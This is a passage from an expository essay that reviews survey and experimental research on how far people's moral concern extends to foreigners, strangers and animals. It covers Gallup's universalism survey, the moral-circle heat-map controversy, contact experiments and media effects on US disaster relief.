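| Chicken, fish, bee | 2.6 |
| Redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.5 |
| Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.1 |

The total combines how many items someone cares about with how much they care about each. Someone who puts all 30 items on the fringes scores 30, and so does someone who puts ten in the inner circle and leaves out the other 20. Twelve of the items aren't human, and only the foreigner and the refugee come from abroad. A high total may therefore reflect concern for forests, so it is a rather indirect measure of concern for all humanity.

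In a later study, people with higher totals said they were more willing to sacrifice their lives for others, including people in Africa, but the correlation was only about 0.25. The researchers also tested behaviour by inviting people to join a letter-writing campaign for an animal rights group. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 6 per cent higher odds of joining, but this is evidence of concern for animals, not for foreigners.

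### Dividing $1,000

For the largest survey of this kind, reported in *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), Gallup interviewed 63,788 people in 60 countries, which together hold 85 per cent of the world's population. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a sum scaled to their country's income, between two people with the same standard of living. One question paired a random stranger from the respondent's own country with a random stranger "from anywhere in the world". Others paired a relative, friend, neighbour, co-religionist or member of the same ethnic group with a stranger from the same country. The researchers call the percentage given to the more distant person "universalism", so a score of 50 means an equal split.

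About 27 per cent of people split the money equally on average, while 6 per cent always gave everything to the closer person. Averaged across countries, people gave 37.5 per cent to the foreign stranger. The researchers assume that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more he already has, and that it does so at a particular rate. Under that assumption, someone who gives the foreigner a share *s* weighs the foreigner's interests at *s*/(1 − *s*) times a compatriot's, so a share of 37.5 per cent implies a weight of 0.6.

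The health ministry in the first section should cure five foreigners rather than one citizen if it gives a foreigner's interests more than 0.2 times the weight of a citizen's. Giving the foreign stranger more than $167 implies a weight above 0.2. The average amount given was well above $167, which implies that the ministry should choose the foreign programme. But respondents didn't want their governments to act this way. Most strongly agreed that their government should focus on the poor at home rather than the poor elsewhere. Even the most universalist respondents averaged no more than about 1.7 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree).

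The sharing task probably makes people look more impartial than they are. Respondents give up nothing with either choice, and an equal split is an easy answer, which people gave in half of all cases. The scores are therefore better for comparing people than for estimating how much weight anyone gives to a foreigner.

The researchers also asked a random half of respondents to do what they thought was morally right. This reduced the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points, from 63.4 per cent. Most people who favour their own evidently think it is right to do so, much like the person who answers Singer by saying that everyone may favour their own society. They don't see it as a lapse from a principle of equal concern. Myrdal's account of race in the United States relied on people's discomfort at breaking a rule they professed, and there is much less of that discomfort to appeal to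 here.

### The heat map

The best-known picture of moral circles comes from *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019). Among more than 14,000 visitors to a research website, more conservative people identified less with all humanity (a correlation of −0.34) and more with their own country (0.28). In another study, 131 Americans divided 100 "moral units" among 16 categories, from immediate family to everyone in the country, all mammals and "all things in existence". More conservative participants gave more of their units to the human categories.

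The same 131 people also clicked on the ring that marked how far their own moral circle extended. The researchers turned the clicks into two heat maps, which show conservatives' clicks concentrated near the middle and liberals' near the edge. Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, reports that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used the maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their friends and families.

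The maps can't show this, because someone who clicked on the ring for all living things meant that her circle reaches that far and includes her family. The paper's caption makes the maps easy to misread by describing them as "indicating highest moral allocation". The two maps also use different colour scales, so the hottest colour stands for 20 on the liberals' map and 12 on the conservatives'. Big Think explained the clicks correctly but still wrote in a caption that liberals "focus more on the outer circles".

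Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the claim directly in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, using ring ratings from a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, another 3,201 people from earlier online samples and 899 new participants. Liane Young worked on both this paper and the 2019 one. Every ideological group gave family and friends the most concern. In the representative sample, people who cared more about outsiders also tended to care more about their relatives. When the 899 new participants had to divide 100 points, liberals gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends, but close relationships still came first. According to Dolan, ideology often explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the differences in concern for distant beings.

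The answer format matters because people can widen their circle on the ring scale without giving anyone less concern, but under a fixed budget, giving more to some means giving less to others. The ring scale suits moral standing, which isn't scarce. A person can think that cruelty to a foreigner is wrong without thinking less of her brother. The fixed budget is more realistic for money and time, which are scarce.

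Removing the budget has its own problems. When Waytz and colleagues let 263 people hand out as many units as they liked, the totals ranged from 10 to a 1 followed by 53 zeros. They found no difference between liberals and conservatives in total concern, but a few very large answers can distort any comparison of such totals.

### Differences between countries

If wealth, safety or connectivity widens moral concern, people in rich, safe or well-connected countries should have wider moral circles. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) gave the ring scale to 6,665 people at 41 universities in 36 countries. Only about 4 per cent of the variation in scores lay between countries. Income per head, general prosperity, democracy and the murder rate all failed to predict a country's average score. Within countries, people who trusted others more, or who saw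 a smaller gap between rich and poor, had somewhat higher scores. Actual inequality was unrelated to scores.

This is only weak evidence against Buchanan and Powell's theory that inclusive morality spreads where life is secure. The participants were on average 21 years old, and a student at a university in Uganda may live more securely than most Ugandans. Countries typically differed by about 2.3 points out of 90, and the margin of error on the effect of prosperity was about 2.6 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The finding that people's perceptions matter more than official statistics does fit Buchanan and Powell's emphasis on believed threats, although wider concern might equally make people more trusting.

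*Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern*, a later analysis, looked at the order in which people rank others. It found that 11 of the 13 rankings it took from the original American study held on average across the 41 groups. Family and friends nearly always came first and criminals last. The analysis has the same number of participants and samples as the 36-country study, so the two almost certainly share their data and don't count as independent evidence.

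Dolan (2026), in *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*, reports that only 21 of the 41 groups ranked foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. The scale combines foreigners with political opponents and people of other religions, so a low ranking may reflect dislike of the other party more than indifference to people abroad. Still, we would hardly expect this result if concern had spread in the order Lecky described, to all humanity before animals and nature. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, found a similar split in surveys of more than 640,000 people. At least a quarter valued nature above human beings, and about 35 per cent valued human beings above nature.

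The sharing task, which covers ordinary adults as well as students, gives clearer evidence about wealth. The amount people gave to the foreign stranger was unrelated to their country's income per head (correlation −0.01). People in richer countries gave less to strangers in their own country when the alternative was a relative, friend or neighbour. Average universalism was lowest in China, India and Israel, at about 26, and highest in Ethiopia, at 46.

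Education didn't have a consistent effect either. Graduates were more universalist than their compatriots in rich Western countries but less universalist in poor and middle-income countries. If schooling makes it harder to privilege one's own interests, as Pinker claims, we would expect graduates to be more universalist everywhere.

Other differences between countries did persist once Cappelen and colleagues took income into account:

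| Characteristic of the country | Correlation with universalism | Same, allowing for income |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Marriage between cousins | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Tight kinship among ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Ancestral reliance on irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Trusting insiders more than outsiders | −0.41 | −0.64 |

Researchers who expected the results for kinship and irrigation reason much as Wright does. They argue that people who farm with relatives or share ditches with neighbours gain most from loyalty to those around them, while people who deal with strangers gain from treating strangers well. But the table doesn't include trade, and the characteristics it does include tend to go together. Christian countries, for example, tend to have fewer cousin marriages, so the figures can't separate the effect of economic life from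 that of religion.

For democracy, Cappelen and colleagues also compared people within countries. Age groups that had spent more of their lives under democracy were more universalist, and so were immigrants from more democratic countries. However, the researchers had reversed the answers of the roughly 6.8 per cent of respondents who appeared to have answered back to front, giving most of the money to the stranger. Without this correction, the effect of experience with democracy was no longer statistically significant.

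The political scientist Gal Ariely (2012) came closer to measuring connectivity by comparing 63 countries on an index of globalisation that covers trade, travel and communication. People in more globalised countries were less patriotic, less willing to fight for their country and less inclined to define the nation by ancestry. These links held when he tested other explanations. But people in more globalised countries identified with their nation just as strongly, and someone who won't fight for their own country doesn't necessarily care more about people in other countries.

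### Citizens of the world

Pollsters have also asked people whether they think of themselves as citizens of the world. Most respondents to the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries every few years, agree that they do, but they can also agree that they belong to their nation. In 2016 a GlobeScan poll for the BBC World Service asked more than 20,000 people in 18 countries whether they felt more like global citizens than citizens of their own country. About 51 per cent said yes. The figure was 56 per cent in emerging economies and 42 per cent in industrialised ones. In Germany it fell from 43 per cent in 2009 to 30 per cent in 2016.

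Germany is near the bottom despite being one of the world's largest exporters, so global identity does not simply rise with wealth or connectivity. Perhaps people respond more to whether their prospects are improving than to how connected they already are. Sampling may also explain part of the contrast, since GlobeScan polled only city dwellers in several of the emerging economies. And people may interpret "global citizen" differently, for example as a taste for travel or a duty to refugees.

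Young people are more likely than their elders to identify with the world. Using the World Values Survey, the political scientist Jai Kwan Jung (2008) concluded that this difference mostly reflects stage of life. If so, today's young cosmopolitans will become more attached to their nations as they grow older, and moral concern won't widen much just because younger generations replace older ones. In the sharing task, an 80-year-old gave the more distant person 4.7 percentage points less than a 20-year-old did, but a survey taken only once can't show whether that is because they are older or because they were born earlier.

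Evidence from children also complicates the idea that moral concern widens as people learn to reason. According to *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), younger children have a wider moral circle than older ones in several domains, so growing up may involve learning whom to exclude.

Surveys over several decades have recorded enormous changes in some attitudes, though. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, and in 2021 the figure was 94 per cent. Such a large change can't be explained by people changing their views as they age. But it concerns attitudes to fellow citizens, and no comparable series measures how much weight people give to foreigners. The ring scale dates from 2016, and the global survey of universalism took place only once, between September 2020 and February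 2021, when governments had closed borders because of Covid-19.

### Paying for strangers

People in rich countries have more reason to be selfish when a survey asks about redistribution. The economists Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch (2025) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries and found that majorities, even in the rich countries, supported policies that would move money from rich countries to poor ones. They then asked 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries about a plan to cap the world's carbon emissions, sell the permits and use the revenue to pay everyone on earth the same basic income. They told respondents that the typical person in their country would lose money. Three-quarters of the Europeans and more than half of the Americans still supported the plan.

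To check whether people claimed support to look generous, the researchers gave some respondents a list of policies that included this one and asked only how many they supported, so nobody had to admit opposing it. The researchers found no sign that people had exaggerated their support.

These results seem to contradict the strong preference for helping the poor at home that Gallup found in the universalism survey, but the questions differed. Gallup's interviewers asked people to weigh the domestic poor against the foreign poor, whereas Fabre's team described a scheme in which every rich country would pay and the respondent's own climate would benefit. People may be willing to share with foreigners in a common effort but not to put them ahead of compatriots. That would fit Wright's argument, since a shared danger gives the rich a reason to join, but it doesn't show how much they would do for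 people whose troubles don't affect them.

### The belief that morality is declining

Most people think that morality is getting worse. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) reports this belief in at least 60 countries, and surveys show that Americans have held it for at least 70 years. People attribute the decline both to individuals becoming less moral as they age and to each generation being less moral than the last.

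Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at surveys that had asked people about their contemporaries, for example whether others treated them with respect or helped strangers. The answers hardly changed over the decades. If people had really become less kind, the answers should have worsened.

They explain the mistake by two habits of mind. People notice bad behaviour more than good, and the news reports plenty of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also stop feeling bad faster than good ones stop feeling good, so the past looks better than it did at the time. If this is right, people should see less decline, or none, when they judge people they know well or periods before their own birth, of which they have no memories. Both predictions held up.

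This finding removes a common objection to the claim that moral concern has widened, but it doesn't support the claim. If everyday kindness has stayed about the same for decades, the general decline is an illusion, and perhaps any general improvement is too. Most of the survey questions are about how people treat those they meet, which could stay constant while attitudes to foreigners or minorities changed a great deal. People may also judge by a rising standard, as Fariss argued about human rights reports, in which case steady ratings would hide some improvement.

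### From answers to conduct

It is unclear how much these attitudes affect behavior. Cappelen and colleagues compared their scores with answers to a separate question about whether people had helped a stranger in the past month. People who split the money equally were about six percentage points more likely to say they had than people who gave everything to the closer person, in both rich and poor countries. The link is small, and both measures are self-reported.

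Comparisons with what governments do gave even less support. The researchers' planned tests of whether more universalist countries differed in foreign aid, environmental protection and several other respects mostly found no significant relationship. Aid budgets depend on a country's wealth, alliances and history as well as on its voters' sympathies, so a weak link wouldn't prove that the answers were insincere. But if a government spends almost nothing abroad, a foreigner who needs medicine gains little from its citizens' willingness to give a hypothetical stranger $375.

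## Experiments on trade, contact and moral argument

The global survey showed that how much people share with foreigners varies between countries, but not why. Experimenters can come closer to the cause by randomly assigning people to trade with outsiders, meet them or read an argument about them. Random assignment matters because people who choose to deal with outsiders may have cared about them already. Much of the best-known research on trade measures behaviour with experimental games but doesn't assign trade at random, so its findings about trade are correlations.

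### A local pool and a world pool

Nancy Buchan and colleagues (2009) gave adults in Iran, South Africa, Argentina, Russia, Italy and the United States ten tokens each, with each token worth about 50 US cents. Players could keep each token or put it in a local pool or a world pool. The researchers doubled the local pool and divided it among four people from the area. They tripled the world pool and divided it among twelve people, eight of them in other countries.

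| Where the player puts one token | Player receives | Three other locals receive in total | Eight foreigners receive in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Local pool | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| World pool | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |

A purely selfish player keeps every token. A player who gives locals the same weight as herself and foreigners a weight of *w* values a token at 2 in the local pool and at 1 + 2*w* in the world pool, so she chooses the world pool only if *w* is above 0.5. Buchan's team found that people in more globalised countries and individuals who took more part in global networks favoured the world pool more. In follow-up work on the same games, *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* attributes part of this link to a sense of belonging to a wider community. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023), in *Global social identity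 predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, found that people who identified with all humanity supported local and national goals just as strongly, so this sense of belonging does not seem to weaken other loyalties.

But the study did not assign people to be more or less globalised, and someone who already likes foreigners is more likely to make friends abroad. Six countries are also too few to establish a trend across countries. A much larger study, *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game the two towns at the river crossing played. Players cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, to a similar degree in every nation. The nations differ greatly in how connected they are, so if connection strongly reduced favouritism, the more connected ones should have shown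 visibly less of it. The two results may be compatible, because the world pool also produced the largest total, and connected people may be readier to join a profitable venture with foreigners without being any less partial.

Profit does seem to affect how much people contribute to global cooperation. In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, an online experiment with 1,401 people, players contributed less to a global project when they could also cooperate locally. Raising the rewards from the global project restored their contributions.

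### Markets and fairness to strangers

Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, studied 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Tanzanian foragers to wage workers in Ghana and Missouri. In one of their three games, a player divided a day's local wage with an anonymous person who had no say. Average offers ranged from 26 to 47 per cent. The researchers measured market integration as the share of calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. In communities where this share was 20 percentage points higher, people offered between 2 and 3.4 percentage points more, depending on the game.

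This fairly strong correlation persisted when the researchers controlled for income, wealth, education and community size. But two populations in New Guinea made generous offers although they bought little food, so markets aren't the only source of generosity. Fairness may also have helped markets to grow, and Henrich and colleagues think the two developed together. The anonymous partner came from the player's own community, so the game tested fairness to nearby strangers and gives little evidence about fairness to foreigners.

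In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) compared how often the folktales of 943 pre-industrial societies used words for universal values, such as "justice" and "tolerance", with how often they used words such as "family", "homeland" and "obedience". Societies whose tales mentioned trade and money more often also leaned further towards universal values. Education had the opposite association, which fits poorly with Pinker's account of reading and schooling.

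To test whether markets caused this difference, Enke used geography. Societies near old trade routes, or in places with varied vegetation, had more to exchange for reasons unrelated to their morals. When he counted only the variation in markets that geography predicted, the estimated effect was about three times as large or more. This method works only if the routes affected morality through trade alone. But religion also spread along trade routes, and Enke took his measure of them from a study of how Islam did so. He also found that tales of universal values were more common among peoples who believed in a moralising god. Preachers may therefore have caused some of the effect he attributes to markets. That would still be an effect of connectivity, but through exposure instead of interdependence.

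Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, reduced the problem of comparing very different societies by comparing neighbours. They gave 543 people in 13 Greenland villages tasks that tested whether they would break a rule. They report that people who took part in the market economy discriminated less between their own community and outsiders than people who lived by traditional subsistence. However, the study did not randomly assign villagers to either way of life, and those who prefer wage work may differ in other ways from those who prefer hunting.

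### Giving people something to trade

In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo assigned a form of trade at random. They recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the March 2015 election and offered 1,036 of them assets worth $50 or $100. The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, and participants could trade them for up to seven weeks. Support for parties sceptical of peace talks was 36 per cent in the control group and 4 to 5 percentage points lower among those offered assets. Support for parties that wanted to restart the talks was 25 per cent in the control group and 4 to 6 points higher among those offered assets. The effect on voting intentions was still visible a year later.

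Participants who no longer held any shares by election day changed their votes at least as much as those who did, so they weren't simply voting to raise the value of their shares. Participants had come to see peace as better for Israel's economy and to give economic questions more importance, and these two changes account for about 30 per cent of the increase in their support for peace initiatives. Palestinian shares had about the same effect as Israeli ones, although Israeli shares performed better and held people's interest more. These results support Wright's claim that a stake in the wider economy makes people less willing to fight, but they give no sign that the voters cared more about Palestinians for their own sake.

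In a related trial, *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust*, by Jha, Shayo and Weiss, found that holding or trading shares made Israelis about 6 percentage points more likely to say that most people can be trusted. That increase is a quarter of the control group's average, a large effect for seven weeks of trading. Trust makes it easier to deal with strangers, but people can trust strangers without being willing to give anything up for them.

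Some kinds of market may work the other way. Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and morality*, randomly paid 180 online workers either for their own output or according to how they ranked against a competitor. Competition changed workers' views about sacrificing one person to save five, including when the people at risk had a different skin colour, but in opposite directions in poorer and richer countries. The experiment had eight versions with about 22 people in each, far too few to support such a complicated result.

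In a better-known experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) offered people money to let a laboratory mouse die. About 46 per cent accepted €10 when they decided alone, while about 76 per cent would let a mouse die for that much or less when they bargained in a market. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later attributed much of the difference to people in the market making the decision repeatedly.

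### Meeting the other side

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice if they meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of the authorities. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies of this idea and found that contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of a population thought well of a group, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 67 per cent.

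Most of these studies couldn't establish cause and effect. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, point out that just 5 per cent were experiments, and that less prejudiced people seek out contact. They found only 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. The average effect was still 0.39, but the larger studies found smaller effects, which suggests that researchers left small studies with disappointing results unpublished.

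Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, avoided much of this problem by including only experiments whose researchers had publicly registered their plans and main outcomes in advance. He found 41, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations | Share thinking well of the group, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | about 71% |
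| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39 | about 69% |
| Lowe | 41 pre-registered experiments | 0.08 | 54% |

Lowe's figure is for contact alone. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an effect of 0.13. Meeting all four of Allport's conditions didn't increase the average effect. In two Norwegian trials, soldiers of different ethnicity or sex cooperated intensively, sharing rooms throughout an eight-week boot camp. Sharing a room with minority soldiers improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but didn't change their view of whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live. Men who shared rooms with women had more egalitarian attitudes afterwards, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

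The most promising results come from online contact, where effects were about 0.25 standard deviations larger. In six of the seven online experiments participants met supporters of a rival political party, and in the seventh people of another religion, mostly by text message. In one experiment, Americans who discussed the 2020 election with an opponent felt less hostile to the other party three days later, by 0.36 standard deviations. People may be less anxious when they type than when they meet, but they may also find it easier to guess which answers the researchers hope for. The effects may also fade. Erik Santoro and David Broockman (2022) had Democrats and Republicans talk by video about a neutral subject, and the resulting warmth had largely gone after three months.

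Someone who met a new person every day for 80 years would meet about 29,000 of the world's more than eight billion people, so contact can widen moral concern to all humanity only if good feeling towards the people one has met extends to those one hasn't. The evidence on this is discouraging. Effects of contact on attitudes to the other group as a whole were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. In northern Iraq, Salma Mousa randomly placed Christian footballers in all-Christian teams or teams mixed with Muslims. Six months after the league ended, those from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But they were no more likely to go to a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, or to give to a charity that served both groups.

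Two trials in India bear on Wright's theory because they varied how much people needed each other. Lowe assigned cricketers of different castes to play either with or against each other. Playing together made them friendlier across caste lines, but playing against each other did not and may have done harm. In a West Bengal factory, Arkadev Ghosh put Hindus in teams with Muslims. Hindus' attitudes to Muslims improved only in jobs that required constant coordination, even though mixing made those teams less productive. Interdependence can evidently change how people feel as well as how they behave, at least towards fellow citizens in the same village or factory.

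Contact can also backfire. WZB's *Intergroup Contact* describes a trial with Syrian refugees and young Lebanese in places where refugees made up a quarter of the population. According to Lowe, those who took mixed classes became less prejudiced but were 5 percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. He estimates that about a quarter of future contact programmes would have a negative effect.

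### Reading an argument and then giving

Singer's theory is easier to test, because experimenters can give people an argument. In his best-known argument, Singer claims that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should also give money to save a child far away. Matthew Lindauer and colleagues (2020), including Singer, gave some participants a version of this argument, along with an evolutionary explanation of why people favour victims nearby, and showed others an appeal built around a picture of one needy child. Both increased donations, by amounts that did not differ significantly, and combining them did not work significantly better than using either alone.

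The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues had less success with arguments. In four experiments they gave people an argument for charity, a story about a child whom charity had helped, both, or an unrelated text. In most of them, participants had a 10 per cent chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. The story raised the average gift by about a dollar, while arguments alone did little.

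Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for an argument that would persuade readers to give. Singer and Lindauer won with a short text about trachoma, an infection that blinds children and costs very little to treat. They asked readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight, suggested that many would pay $25,000 or more, and argued that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much. Readers offered about $4 of a possible $10, compared with about $2.60 in the control group.

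This result supports Singer's view that an argument can move people to spend money on strangers. But the winning argument requires much less than equal concern. In the terms of the health ministry example, *w* need only be above 0.001, which almost anyone who grants foreigners moral standing will accept. The argument also relies on readers' partiality toward their own child to make its impartial point.

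Arguments have had some effect on everyday habits as well. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned discussion groups in large philosophy courses, 1,143 students in all, to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Meals containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of campus food purchases among students who studied meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. In a follow-up with 730 students, all read an argument for vegetarianism and half also watched footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong rose from 37 to 54 per cent, whether or not students saw the film, but meat purchases fell only among those who saw it. Hume would have expected this gap between accepting a conclusion and acting on it, though the researchers had receipts for just 113 people.

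### One child or a million

Charities have long believed that people give more to a single named victim than to many described by statistics. In the classic study of this, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to donate. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

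This "identifiable victim effect" now looks doubtful. A review of many such studies found only a very small average effect, and Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) later repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference. The donations were hypothetical, which may have made people answer less carefully, so the new result doesn't show that the original one was wrong. But if Rokia's story was a weaker appeal than researchers believed, it is less impressive that Lindauer's argument matched a similar appeal.

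Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) found that people felt less compassion for two needy children than for one, and gave less, an effect they call compassion fade. In other studies, concern hardly grows as the numbers rise. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

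Suppose that people's concern for a group grows with the square root of its size. Five foreigners then matter only about 2.2 times as much as one, so a health ministry that acts on this concern should cure them ahead of one citizen only if *w* is above 0.45, compared with 0.2 if concern grew in proportion to size. The whole human race would matter about as much as 89,000 individuals considered one at a time. Someone could sincerely include everyone on earth in her moral circle and still give each of them almost no weight when choosing between large groups.

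Concern for billions of people therefore can't consist mainly of feeling for each of them. It has to rely on arithmetic and on rules and institutions, which Buchanan and Powell say let people go beyond their feelings. William Fox found another solution in his pamphlet on the sugar boycott, where he turned a trade in millions of people into a number that a household could care about.

### What an afternoon can show about centuries

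When Buchan's team published its results, the anthropologist Dan Sperber asked in Cognition and Culture's *The future of human cooperation* whether an experiment could help us choose between optimism and pessimism about humanity. He called the findings "minuscule evidence". The stakes in these games are usually a few dollars, and most of the trials last between a few minutes and a few months. These experiments can show that a cause can change people, and roughly how much at first, but the effect over centuries also depends on how much of each change lasts.

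Suppose contact shifts each generation's attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, Lowe's figure, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated change survives to the next generation. The total change then approaches 0.08/(1 − *r*). If half survives, the total approaches 0.16, but if nine-tenths survives, it approaches 0.8, which is a very large change in a society's attitudes. A small effect in an experiment therefore doesn't rule out a large historical one, though even a large effect wouldn't explain much if it faded within months. Hardly any of these trials followed people for more than a year, and none measured what participants passed on to their children.

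Experiments also hold constant much of what changed historically. If a researcher persuades 500 people scattered across a country, their neighbours, employers and laws stay the same. Abolitionists, by contrast, changed what respectable people could say in public, which put pressure on people who had never read a pamphlet. Most participants today, like Myrdal's Americans, already say that all human beings count, so an argument that raises donations now might have done nothing in a society where few people believed this.

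Average effects can also hide large effects on a few people, who may be enough to start a movement. Writing his prize essay made Clarkson a campaigner for life. If a moral argument has that effect on one reader in ten thousand, an experiment with a thousand readers will probably miss it.

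## Studies of print, broadcasting and social media

In a 2010 preface to *The Expanding Circle*, Singer wrote that instant and almost free worldwide communication was affecting every part of life, including ethics. Myrdal had thought in 1944 that communication was already weakening American racism, so Singer wondered how much more to expect from a network that reached communities largely cut off from other people's ideas. He called this an experiment that nobody could now stop, and wrote that its effect on the circle of concern "remains to be seen."

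Nobody can compare the connected world with an identical unconnected one, so researchers have looked for circumstances that kept a message from some people for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal or a fault that takes Facebook offline. If those people then behave differently from similar people who got the message, the message is probably the cause.

### Novels in letters

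Nobody has found such an accident for the eighteenth-century novel, so the argument that it widened moral concern depends mainly on timing. The historian Lynn Hunt made that argument in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007). Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* and *Clarissa* and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie*, all told largely through the characters' letters, were among the most popular books in Europe in the decades before the American and French declarations of rights. A gentleman who read *Pamela* spent hundreds of pages reading a maidservant's thoughts, in her own words, as she resisted her master. Hunt argued that such readers learned to feel that people of every rank and both sexes had the same kind of inner life, and that this made equal rights seem obvious. She thought the same change turned readers against judicial torture in the 1760s.

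Thomas Jefferson is an awkward case for Hunt. In 1771 he recommended all three novels for a friend's library. Five years later he wrote that all men are created equal, and over his lifetime he owned more than 600 people. She answers that once people have declared rights in general terms, excluded groups can claim them one after another. French revolutionaries did extend rights to Protestants, Jews and finally slaves within about five years. But that explanation relies more on reasoning from a stated principle, as Singer's does, and on the revolt in Saint-Domingue than on novels. The historian Samuel Moyn objects that the rights people claimed in 1776 and 1789 belonged to the citizens of a nation, so they had little to do with concern for foreigners.

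Psychologists have tested part of Hunt's theory by giving people fiction to read. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a few pages of literary fiction were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Three groups of researchers, with 792 participants between them, then failed to reproduce the result. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) combined 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved people's grasp of what others think and feel by about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 56th.

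People can understand what others think and feel without caring about them, as a good swindler does. The literary scholar Suzanne Keen looked for evidence that novel-readers go on to help real people and found very little. She suspects that readers feel freely for characters partly because characters can't ask them for anything. A half-hour trial can't rule out that years of novel-reading changed a generation, but it gives Hunt's theory only slight support.

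### Storms, volcanoes and the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a 15-year-old wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, a storm in India had killed 250 people. The networks reported that storm, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for American aid.

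Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They couldn't simply compare disasters that made the news with those that didn't, because worse disasters attract both reporters and aid. So they used two measures of competing news that were unrelated to how much help the victims needed: whether the Olympic Games were on, and how many minutes newscasts gave to their top three stories. On the night of O. J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, for example, those stories took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

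| Competing news | Change in the chance of US television coverage | Change in the chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes for the top three stories | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| The Olympic Games | −5 percentage points | −6 percentage points |

These are large changes, since only about 10 per cent of the disasters got coverage and 20 per cent got relief. If busy news days affect relief only by pushing disasters off the air, a 4-point fall in coverage caused a 3-point fall in relief. Coverage would then raise the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points for disasters that only just make or miss the news. Combining both measures, Eisensee and Strömberg put the figure at 68 points, with a wide margin of error. They estimate that the average effect across all disasters is at most 16 points, because the worst disasters get relief and the smallest get none,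 with or without coverage.

The effect persisted when the researchers left out the third of each year with the most competing news, which suggests it did not arise only because officials were too distracted on busy days to notice a flood. Officials have no obvious reason to be more generous on a quiet news day than on an ordinary one, unless floods get more television coverage on quiet days.

This is good evidence that exposure leads to help for people who have nothing to offer in return, the kind of help that interdependence explains least well. It doesn't show that the public cared, though, because Eisensee and Strömberg can't tell whether viewers pressed the government to act or officials wanted good publicity. Declaring a disaster was also cheap, since for most of the period it let an ambassador spend at most $25,000 at first.

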